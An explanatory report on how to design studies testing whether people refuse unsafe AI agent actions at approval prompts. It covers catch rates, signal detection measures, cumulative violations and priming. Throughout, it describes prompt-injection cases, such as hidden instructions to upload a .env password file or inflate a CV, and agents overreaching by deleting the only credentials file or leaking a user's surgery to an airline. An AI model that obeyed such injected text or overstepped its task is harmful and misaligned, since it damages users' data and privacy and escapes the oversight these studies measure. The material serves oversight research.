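# Testing whether people catch unsafe AI agent actions: how to design the study, and why single-decision tests overstate protection

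## Approval prompts for AI agents and the ways they are tested

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine such models with ordinary software to call and run external tools. People use agents to write and test software, book travel, sort email and move files. Agents can do real damage, so many products pause before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which is a request for the user to allow or deny the action. Approval prompts are one kind of safety interface, a screen or control that lets a user stop or limit what an agent does.

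A safety interface protects people only if they refuse unsafe requests. To test whether they do, researchers can show people single requests and ask them to approve or refuse each one, or let people work with an agent for a while and count the unsafe requests they approve. The two methods may produce very different results for the same interface.

### From an instruction to a click

The language model inside an agent can only write text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and its details, such as reading a particular file, sending an email or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the operation and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that this arrangement lets software between the model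 and the tools inspect each call and hold it back before it runs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer to approve certain actions when it runs in Manual mode. When a developer types "fix the login page", the agent reads the relevant files without needing permission, asks before it edits one of them, and then writes a call to run the project's tests. Claude Code checks that call against any rules the developer has saved, starting with rules that forbid it, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it. If no rule matches, it holds the command and shows a prompt. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

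The developer can answer in four ways. The first is a plain yes, which runs the tests once and returns their output to the model. The second also saves a rule approving commands that begin the same way. This rule applies to later sessions in the same project, so one click can approve commands the developer has not yet seen. The third approves the command and switches the session to automated review. The fourth is no, which stops the agent's turn unless the developer types a reason, in which case the agent can try another approach.

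Checking an approval prompt is not difficult for a person who is paying attention to it. But Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single instruction such as "refactor the authentication module" can bring up dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and outside request. Developers may also be focusing on the code instead of the prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a gap that could easily be chance. These are self-reports, but they matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so a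 careful code review would not catch it.

### Where unsafe requests come from

An unsafe request is a proposed action that the user should refuse. Attackers can cause such requests by hiding instructions in a web page, file or email that an agent may read, a technique known as prompt injection. This can work because an agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose the developer's agent opens the setup notes of a downloaded library, and the notes contain an instruction to send `.env`, the file that holds the project's passwords, to an outside address "for validation". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an attack of this sort. If the injection works, the agent writes a command that uploads the passwords, and the developer gets a prompt asking whether to run it. An unsafe request is called adversarial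 if it results from an attacker's manipulation or if a researcher plants it to imitate such a request.

Overreach does not require an attacker. It happens when an agent goes past the limits of the user's task while working on it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish. Another, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. They call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user's request authorized, explicitly or by implication, and also either changes something or reads from a listed set of sensitive places.

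Most of the difficulty lies in determining what a request permits by implication. Ordinary users seldom state the permitted scope explicitly. When Qu and colleagues removed such a statement from otherwise identical requests, the share of Claude Code runs containing an overeager action rose from 0% to 17.1%.

Anthropic's list of causes also includes honest mistakes, where the agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy, and models that pursue goals of their own. To the person at the prompt, both look much like overreach, since nobody asked for the action. Injection can look different because the action may have little to do with the task, such as uploading a password file during work on a login page. Overreach tends to resemble sensible problem-solving taken too far. A study that plants only blatant attacks will therefore provide little evidence of how well people catch overreach.

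The catch rate, meaning the share of unsafe requests that users refuse, depends partly on which borderline actions the researcher counts as unsafe. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands, and counted as overreach any action that the day's stated goals did not require. This included both posting publicly that the user was travelling and calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 7 allowed the post and 30 allowed the call, and it seems unlikely that all 30 were careless.

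### The main kinds of safety interface

With per-action approval, as in the login example, each action of a given type waits for a click. Wang and colleagues found some form of approval during the task in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. A warning adds a judgment to the request, such as that a deletion is permanent or that an address is outside the company. Browsers do the same when a website's security certificate is faulty. The user still decides, so a warning is useful only to the extent that it changes what the user notices or does.

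Standing rules let people decide before an action comes up. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. "Allow" lets the action run, "never" blocks it, and "ask" produces an ordinary approval prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt.

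In automated review, a second model makes routine approval decisions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits the files and connections it can reach, and it requests approval to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user answers these requests by default but can pass them to a reviewer agent instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that automated review would become the default on most of the company's plans, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on all of them. Users in this mode still see a prompt for any action covered by an explicit "ask" rule, and Anthropic's documentation states that prompting resumes after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

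The interface changes how many requests a person judges, and which ones. Over the same 18 actions, participants in Yan's study faced 18 prompts under per-action approval, 10 under automated review and an average of 10.9 under standing rules.

Products also mix these methods, and the settings screen may not show this. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Anyone testing a safety interface has to record which requests the person saw, because people can't refuse requests they were never shown.

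### One command, two tests

A researcher could put the earlier command, which uploads `.env` to an outside address, in an online questionnaire. The participant reads two sentences about a coding project, looks at the prompt, chooses "allow" or "deny" and moves on to the next item. This is a single-decision test, a study that scores isolated judgments, usually made with the participant's full attention.

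The researcher could instead have the participant repair a login page with a coding agent. The participant first sees thirty-nine ordinary prompts, such as those to run the tests, edit a file or install a package. The fortieth is for the upload command, worded exactly as in the questionnaire. This is a whole-session test, in which people work continuously with an agent and the researcher measures what they have allowed by the end.

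Both designs are in use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 people short scenarios about a personal assistant and recorded which data they would let it share. The researchers also told participants that the assistant's tools might be malicious or might collect more data than necessary. Isolated judgments suited the study because it aimed to learn people's preferences well enough to predict them. The answers do not measure how well people protect themselves while working.

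For its 2026 comparison of manual and automated review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Yan's simulated day falls between the two designs, because its 18 requests came one after another but the participants had no work of their own to do.

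The upload command is identical in the questionnaire and at prompt forty. The circumstances differ in at least five ways.

The most obvious difference is in what people expect. A person who opens a page of permission questions can guess that some of the right answers are "deny", but a developer who is thinking about a login page when the fortieth prompt appears has no particular reason to expect an attack in the next minute.

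Prevalence, the share of requests shown that are unsafe, also changes. A ten-item questionnaire might contain five unsafe requests (50%), while the coding session has one in forty (2.5%). In ordinary work, prevalence is presumably much lower still.

The developer's attention may also fade over a session because the prompts are repetitive. By the fortieth prompt, the developer has answered thirty-nine similar ones and had no reason to refuse any of them.

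Judging a command also interrupts the developer's other work during the session, whereas it is the only task in the questionnaire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time.

Stakes are hard to reproduce in a test. In a questionnaire, neither approving nor refusing an action has real consequences. In real work, approval could leak the company's credentials, while refusal stops the agent and delays the work. A laboratory session can reproduce the delay fairly easily, but usually not the leak. A whole-session test therefore does not necessarily give more accurate results, because participants with nothing to lose may approve a command that they would have stopped on their own machine.

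### What a test can overstate

The claim that single-decision tests overstate protection can mean two things. It may mean that people catch a larger share of unsafe requests in the test than they do at work. It may also mean that the test exaggerates the advantage of one interface over another. Write *T* for a catch rate in the test and *W* for the catch rate in working use, with subscripts for a new interface A and an old interface B. The test overstates the absolute protection of A if *T*<sub>A</sub> > *W*<sub>A</sub>. It overstates the advantage of A if *T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub> > *W*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub>. Neither inequality implies the other, as some invented figures show:

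| What the test overstates | A in test | B in test | A at work | B at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rates only | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| A's advantage only | 70% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Both | 90% | 70% | 22% | 20% |

Which error matters depends on the decision. A designer choosing between two prompts can tolerate the error in the top row, because A is still better by 20 points. But a company deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database needs to know that people will miss 60% of the unsafe requests. Yan's main result is a comparison that would suit the designer's decision, since it found that per-action approval blocked about 20 percentage points more overreach than standing rules did. A reader can accept that per-action approval blocks more and still doubt that the gap would be the same size after a month of daily use.

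Single-decision tests can also underrate an interface relative to its alternatives. Suppose an interface's only advantage is that it halves the number of prompts, so people are less tired when they answer the rest. A questionnaire that shows one prompt at a time cannot measure that advantage, so the interface will look no better than the one it was meant to replace.

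## Choosing what to measure: one decision or the whole session

A participant who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100% but gets no work done. A catch rate therefore means little without the wrongful refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that people refuse. In Yan's study, people who approved each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while 94.1% of the actions needed for the day's work went ahead. With automated review, the figures were 53.9% and 96.9%. Because most of the needed actions went ahead, participants can't have blocked overreach by refusing nearly everything.

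### Better judgment or more refusals

A new interface can raise the catch rate by helping people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones, or by making them refuse more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists uses of the theory from lie detection to factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

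In this theory, each request arouses some amount of suspicion in the person who reads it. Unsafe requests arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap, because some legitimate commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look dull. The person refuses when the suspicion passes a certain threshold, called the criterion. Write *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the wrongful refusal rate. Sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are then

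*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(90%) = 1.28 and *z*(10%) = −1.28. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion people feel towards unsafe requests and towards legitimate ones. At zero, people cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. People lean towards approving when *c* is positive and towards refusing when it is negative. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula for *c*, which reverses the meaning, so readers should check which convention a paper uses.

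Suppose that people using an old prompt refuse 50% of unsafe requests and 10% of legitimate ones. A designer then adds a red border and the words "This action may be dangerous" to every prompt, whatever the action is. These invented figures show what might happen:

| Prompt | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Red border | 70% | 22% | 1.28 | 0.12 |

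The catch rate has gone up by 20 points because people now refuse more readily, but *d′* has not changed, so they are no better at recognizing danger than before. In the coding session with thirty-nine ordinary prompts and one dangerous one, the developer would now wrongly refuse about nine requests instead of four.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem, because if half of the test requests were unsafe, the red border would raise accuracy from 70% to 74%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers mixes sensitivity with bias, and so does the catch rate minus the wrongful refusal rate.

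A lower threshold may still be worthwhile if a leak does far more harm than an interruption. A changed threshold and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. If the catch rate falls during an agent session, a researcher needs the wrongful refusal rate from the same part of the session to tell which is happening.

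The formulas separate sensitivity from bias cleanly only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for unsafe and legitimate requests. Testing that assumption requires graded answers, such as ratings of how safe each request seems, rather than yes-or-no answers. Small numbers of requests also cause a problem. A participant who refuses all six of six unsafe requests has a catch rate of 100%, and *z*(100%) is infinite. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, for both unsafe and legitimate requests, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. A *d′* from so few requests is very rough, so a study should publish the raw counts as well.

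### From one request to a session

Sensitivity and the criterion both describe single decisions. Someone whose password file has leaked is more interested in whether anything got through at all. Suppose that a session contains *k* unsafe requests and that the person catches each one with probability *p*, regardless of what happened with the others. The probability of catching the first two is *p* × *p*, and the probability of catching all of them is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. On average, the person lets *k*(1 − *p*) unsafe requests through. The table shows the share of sessions in which nothing unsafe gets through:

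| Catch rate per request | 1 unsafe request | 3 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 82% |

If a session contains six unsafe requests, a 90% catch rate leaves almost half of sessions with at least one harmful action. Keeping 95% of those sessions free of harmful actions would take a catch rate of 99.1%. The number of requests also changes the gap between two interfaces. If one catches 80% of unsafe requests and the other 90%, their shares of sessions without a harmful action differ by 10 percentage points for one request, 27 for six, and 11 for twenty, when most sessions with either interface include a harmful action.

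Phishing tests, in which employers send staff imitation scam emails, show how small rates add up over repeated decisions. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 1,300 employees of one organization and more than 13,000 such emails. The rate at which employees fell for the emails averaged 4.2% in the final quarter, but at least 35.5% of employees fell for one at some point.

The formula assumes that everyone catches unsafe requests at the average rate. Suppose half of the participants catch 95% of them and the other half catch 55%. The average is 75%, so the formula gives 0.75<sup>6</sup>, or 18%, as the share of clean sessions. But the careful half would have clean sessions 74% of the time and the careless half 3% of the time, so the true share is 38%. Differences between people always raise the share of clean sessions above the formula's estimate, because the catches cluster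 in the sessions of careful people.

The misses are also concentrated among careless people. In the same example, a careful person lets through 0.3 of the six unsafe requests on average, and a careless one 2.7. If they all have access to the same database, the careless people's misses put it at risk even when the careful people have clean sessions. The phishing data show a similar concentration in practice. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks.

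Differences between requests have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone catches each of five requests 88% of the time, but catches the sixth, which looks routine, only 10% of the time. The average is 75% again, yet only 5% of sessions are clean. The share of clean sessions cannot exceed the catch rate for the hardest request. So few people in Yan's per-action group refused the call to the airport that at most 12% of the group can have blocked all seven overreach actions, although the group blocked about 60% of overreach overall. The airport call is also the most debatable item on the list, so it would be useful to count clean sessions a second time using only the plainly harmful requests.

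*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found large differences by experience and by task. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

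These results allow a rough check of the formula with *k* = 2, which predicts that 16% of people would fix both of their silent defects. The published counts imply that 6 of the 35 people with two usable results (17%) did so. The match may be partly luck, because differences between people and differences between tasks push the figure in opposite directions. Finding errors in finished code also differs from answering an approval prompt.

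One decision can also affect the next. Two of the other tasks contained a blatant defect, which made the checks fail. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a blatant one, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But if people do become more alert after a blatant defect and then less so, their catches will cluster, and *p*<sup>*k*</sup> will be wrong even for a single person.

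For these reasons, a whole-session test should count clean sessions directly. The formula is still useful for planning a study and for roughly estimating what somebody else's catch rate would mean over a day's work.

### Harm that no single prompt shows

So far, each unsafe request has been unsafe by itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a different case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one of the documents cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The user should still refuse, because the file contains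 what they said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognize only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A researcher who labels each prompt separately would miss the cumulative violation, counting "send `report.csv` to the auditor" as legitimate and the approval as correct. The label has to depend on what the user originally asked for and everything the agent has done since. It is often simpler to check at the end of the session whether the raw rows reached the auditor.

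To help people notice such violations, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original instruction word for word at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact action awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, a single statement combines the history and the action: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and approving would transfer it to the auditor. Users have to recognize for themselves that this breaks the instruction, but they can open the recorded steps behind the statement to check it.

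The study tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities, 20 for each of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all earlier steps. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log, so any difference in results between the two should come from how the facts were arranged.

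After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions about scripted requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Six of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Sessions took about 20 minutes. Each row of the table covers 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
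|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact action details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step, but so did legitimate ones, so some of the improvement could, as with the red border, come from people being more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much. With all the volunteers in each group pooled, *d′* rises from 1.26 for the conventional prompt to 1.77 for the ledger, while *c* falls from 0.75 to 0.19. If the ledger had only made people more willing to refuse, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%, but it rose to 76%. People with the ledger were both more willing to refuse and better at picking what to refuse,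 although these figures are approximate because the pooled volunteers had different thresholds.

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. But the conventional prompt may look worse here than it would in real life, because it did not display the user's instruction, which a real user would have written and might remember.

The evidence that the ledger is better than the log is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the change in unsafe approvals at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger might therefore prevent the approval of a fifth of all unsafe requests, or it might slightly increase unsafe approvals. The adjusted change in legitimate approvals was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The ledger seemed to save about five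 seconds per decision compared with the log, but people found both much more demanding than the conventional prompt. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

Volunteers using the ledger approved an average of 1.45 of their six unsafe requests, and those using the log approved 1.95. If all decisions were independent, about 19% of people using the ledger (0.758<sup>6</sup>) would have refused all six, compared with about 9% of those using the log and fewer than 1% of those using the conventional prompt. These percentages are illustrative and not study results, because the study reports only totals for each interface. Differences between the volunteers would make the real shares higher, and a particularly hard scenario would make them lower. Even so, an interface that stops three quarters of unsafe requests could easily leave most sessions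 with at least one violation.

The ledger had no visible advantage for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, though 30 requests are too few to be sure.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements about what the agent had done. In a real product, software would have to generate these statements. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately and found that it flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When the software misses a violation, the person gets no useful statement and may be reassured because everything appears to have been checked. A study that shows people only correct statements therefore measures how well the interface works when the software makes no mistakes.

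### Confidence, felt control and visible checking

Asking people whether they felt in control is easier than planting unsafe requests, but it can miss a weak interface. In Yan's study, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other two designs. Yet the group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, and 33 of its 35 members approved at least one overreach action.

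In the coding study, confidence was no better a guide to whether participants had fixed the defects. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that their solution met all the requirements. Participants gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they had left a silent defect unfixed and rated their confidence. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, but average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

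Researchers might instead record whether people check the agent's work, for example by logging how often they open the details of a request, but this measure can mislead. In the coding study, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but they fixed only 28 of the defects.

One task was to write code that adds up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants examined a risk relevant to the requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the actual defect in 35. They understood the evidence in 30 of those, and fixed the defect in 26. They found the other two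 by less targeted means. If a study logged only whether someone ran a test, nearly all of these people would count as careful.

Some indirect measures were informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful for comparing one person's tasks, but they did not show which people were more thorough than others. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably indicate success.

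A better-looking interface can raise confidence in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that looks things up on the web. Their new interface listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant step in the agent's record. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this and the existing interface to check whether the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, were correct.

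When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. They judged 77% of all answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% with the old (35 of 48). But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. With only twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the interval for the confidence effect only just excludes zero.

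The list of requirements may have caused some of the false confidence. If the agent's record wrongly showed a requirement as met, the new interface put a green check mark beside that requirement. Researchers who measured only speed and confidence would have recommended this design, although there was little sign that it improved people's decisions.

Better information does not always have this effect. In the ledger study, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the ledger than with the log. Confidence is worth recording, but only alongside the actual outcome, so that the two can be compared.

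### What to record

- Whether each request was unsafe and whether the person refused it. This gives the catch rate and the wrongful refusal rate, both for each person and for each request.
- The number of unsafe actions each person let through, and the share of people who let none through. The researcher should check the state of the files, accounts and messages at the end, so that cumulative violations count.
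- The severity of each unsafe action that went ahead, on a scale that the researcher sets before the study begins. In a plain count, buying $12 of unrequested travel insurance weighs as much as permanently deleting a file.
- How much of the legitimate work the person and the agent completed.
- The number of prompts each person saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it analyses to actions that ran without review, some of them because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.
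- The total time people spent on permissions, including any time to set up rules. In Yan's study, people with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but they spent 129 seconds in total against 142, a difference that could be chance.
- Confidence and felt control, as additions to the measures above.

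## Giving participants a job other than looking for danger

All of these measures depend on what participants think they are there to do. People who expect danger read prompts more suspiciously than a developer trying to finish a login page. Researchers who want participants in the developer's state of mind give them a cover task, an ordinary job with a purpose other than safety.

### How a cover task works

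In the login example, the researcher might give participants forty minutes to repair the page with a coding agent and tell them they are done when the supplied tests pass. Prompts appear because the agent needs permission to act. The instructions explain how to answer them in the same tone as how to open a file. Participants know they are in a study, but not that the researcher planted some of the requests or that their answers to the prompts are the main result.

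Having a job to do takes some of participants' attention away from the prompts. It also gives them a reason to approve requests, since every refusal holds up their own work. Neither effect is likely if participants are only told they have a job, as in Yan's simulated day, where they did little besides judge requests.

Hossain and colleagues used no cover task. They asked their volunteers to act as reviewers who approve or deny an agent's proposals, which is a reasonable way to test whether a screen helps people who are trying to judge carefully. Even with the plainest prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. At that pace, the forty prompts in the login session would take eleven minutes to answer, and few developers are likely to spend that long.

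### Where participants pick up the hint

Priming means putting an idea into someone's mind so that it affects what they later notice or choose. Even with a good cover task, the material around the task can prime people to look for danger.

A study can reveal its purpose during recruitment. The screening questionnaire in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a test of a system that reuses people's earlier approvals, included questions on how people usually handle permission prompts and how often they choose "Always Allow" just to make a prompt stop appearing. Anyone who has answered those questions knows what the study is about and may try to do better than usual. Researchers should check the advertisement, the study's title on the recruitment site and every screening question for words such as "security", "risk" and "permission". They can safely ask which tools people use during screening and leave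 questions about habits with prompts until the end of the study.

A consent form can reveal what a carefully worded advertisement left out. The form can truthfully say that the study is about working with an AI assistant, which gives little away. The title, statement of purpose, list of risks and letterhead are all worth checking, because even the name "Usable Security Laboratory" can suggest to participants that the study is about security.

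The verbs matter most in the instructions. Verbs like "repair", "book" and "choose" make the prompts incidental to the task, while "review", "approve or deny" and "supervise" make responding to the prompts the task itself. Practice rounds need the same check, because participants who see an unsafe request during practice learn to expect more unsafe requests.

Directly telling participants to be careful may have very little effect. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 39 people do ordinary web tasks, such as booking a flight, using a fictional person's details. The researchers explicitly told them to avoid privacy violations, but 38 accepted a privacy policy with malicious terms, and 29 typed in sensitive details that the task did not require, such as a credit score.

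The design may have pushed participants towards accepting the terms. To move on from a task, they had to upload a log file that the website produced only when the task was complete, so they could not abandon a suspicious page and continue. Every participant completed every task. The personal details were also invented, so participants risked nothing of their own. The result shows that telling people to be careful does not guarantee that they will be, but it is a poor estimate of how often people would accept such terms for themselves.

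A warning that the product displays is part of what the study is testing, so it should appear as often and as prominently as it would in real use. If researchers add their own warnings to the study's pages, they prime participants to look for danger. Researchers should list every warning that participants see and note whether it came from the product or the study.

Questions asked earlier in a study are the easiest source of hints to overlook, because they look like measurement. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants in all three groups to judge two example actions in each of the four categories that the standing rules covered. That may have taught them which kinds of action to watch for. Repeated measurement can have the same effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test of on-screen risk notices for chatbot users, in which every participant spent a period without the notices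 and then a period with them. One limitation it lists is participants' growing awareness that chatbot risks were being studied. Questions about trust, privacy and past problems with AI should therefore come after the session, and any questions between tasks should be about the work.

Priming every group equally keeps the groups comparable, but it can still distort the difference between interfaces. People who are already alert have less to gain from an interface that works by catching their attention, so priming can hide its advantage. Priming can also exaggerate the advantage of an interface that presents detailed evidence, because primed people may read evidence that busy people would skip.

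### A study that primed people on purpose

In their study of data-access permissions, Wu and colleagues wanted participants to be alert. They recruited 205 people and removed two for invalid responses. Participants read vignettes, which are short scenarios, and answered as if they were in them. They imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. They helped it pick the right tools and data for various requests, then answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data. For each type of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

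The researchers first asked participants how much they valued privacy and what worried them about it. Every permission question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. In 5 of the 20 questions, some of the data was unnecessary.

Participants still shared much of it. What they did depended heavily on whether they had understood that the data was unnecessary:

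| Data | Participant thought it was | Shared | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Necessary | 89% | 11% |
| Necessary | Unnecessary | 67% | 33% |
| Unnecessary | Necessary | 78% | 22% |
| Unnecessary | Unnecessary | 38% | 63% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) When people mistook unnecessary data for necessary, they shared it with the assistant more than three quarters of the time, despite the warning. Even when they knew it was unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared any unnecessary data.

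Some of this sharing may not be a mistake. The researchers treated data as necessary if the tool needed it to do its work, but a person may not mind giving a workspace name to a tool that doesn't need it. Participants shared that kind of data unnecessarily in 89% of instances. They were much warier of sharing sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers 46% of the time when the task required them.

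Wu and colleagues explained that they primed participants so that their choices would reflect their real attitudes to privacy, as they might when someone trains an assistant to make these decisions for them later. A person doing that would presumably be thinking about privacy. Inattentive clicks would also have been poor training data for the model the researchers built to predict such decisions.

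The design therefore works well for finding out what people want to share once they have thought about it. Because it asks separately which data a request needed, it can also distinguish people who misunderstood the request from people who understood it and didn't object. It cannot show how many people would notice an unnecessary item while busy with something else, because every question reminded participants that an item might be unnecessary.

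### Assigned jobs and planted attacks

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid priming participants. They built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people work with an agent that an attacker has already compromised. Each of the 303 participants did three of its nine scenarios in a study that took about 40 minutes. Participants got a role and an objective, such as a project manager who has to select the best-qualified candidate. A short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task.

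Each scenario contained an attack. In the hiring scenario, one candidate's CV contained a hidden instruction for the agent to exaggerate that person's qualifications. In a travel scenario, the description of a ride-booking tool contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare. In another, a secretary agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and entered the user's recent heart surgery in the airline's "special requests" box.

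Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Another saw a small icon and reminder beside every response from the agent. A third group saw a dialog when the agent produced suspicious output, and had to acknowledge the dialog before continuing. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

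| Warning | Noticed something | Stated group size | Group size in results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Reminder with each response | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

The two sets of group sizes both add up to 303, and Li and colleagues do not explain why they differ. The analysis appears to have used groups of 183, 60 and 60, because weighting the three noticing rates by those sizes gives exactly the reported overall rate of 14.1%. Weighting them by 101, 103 and 99 gives 17.8%.

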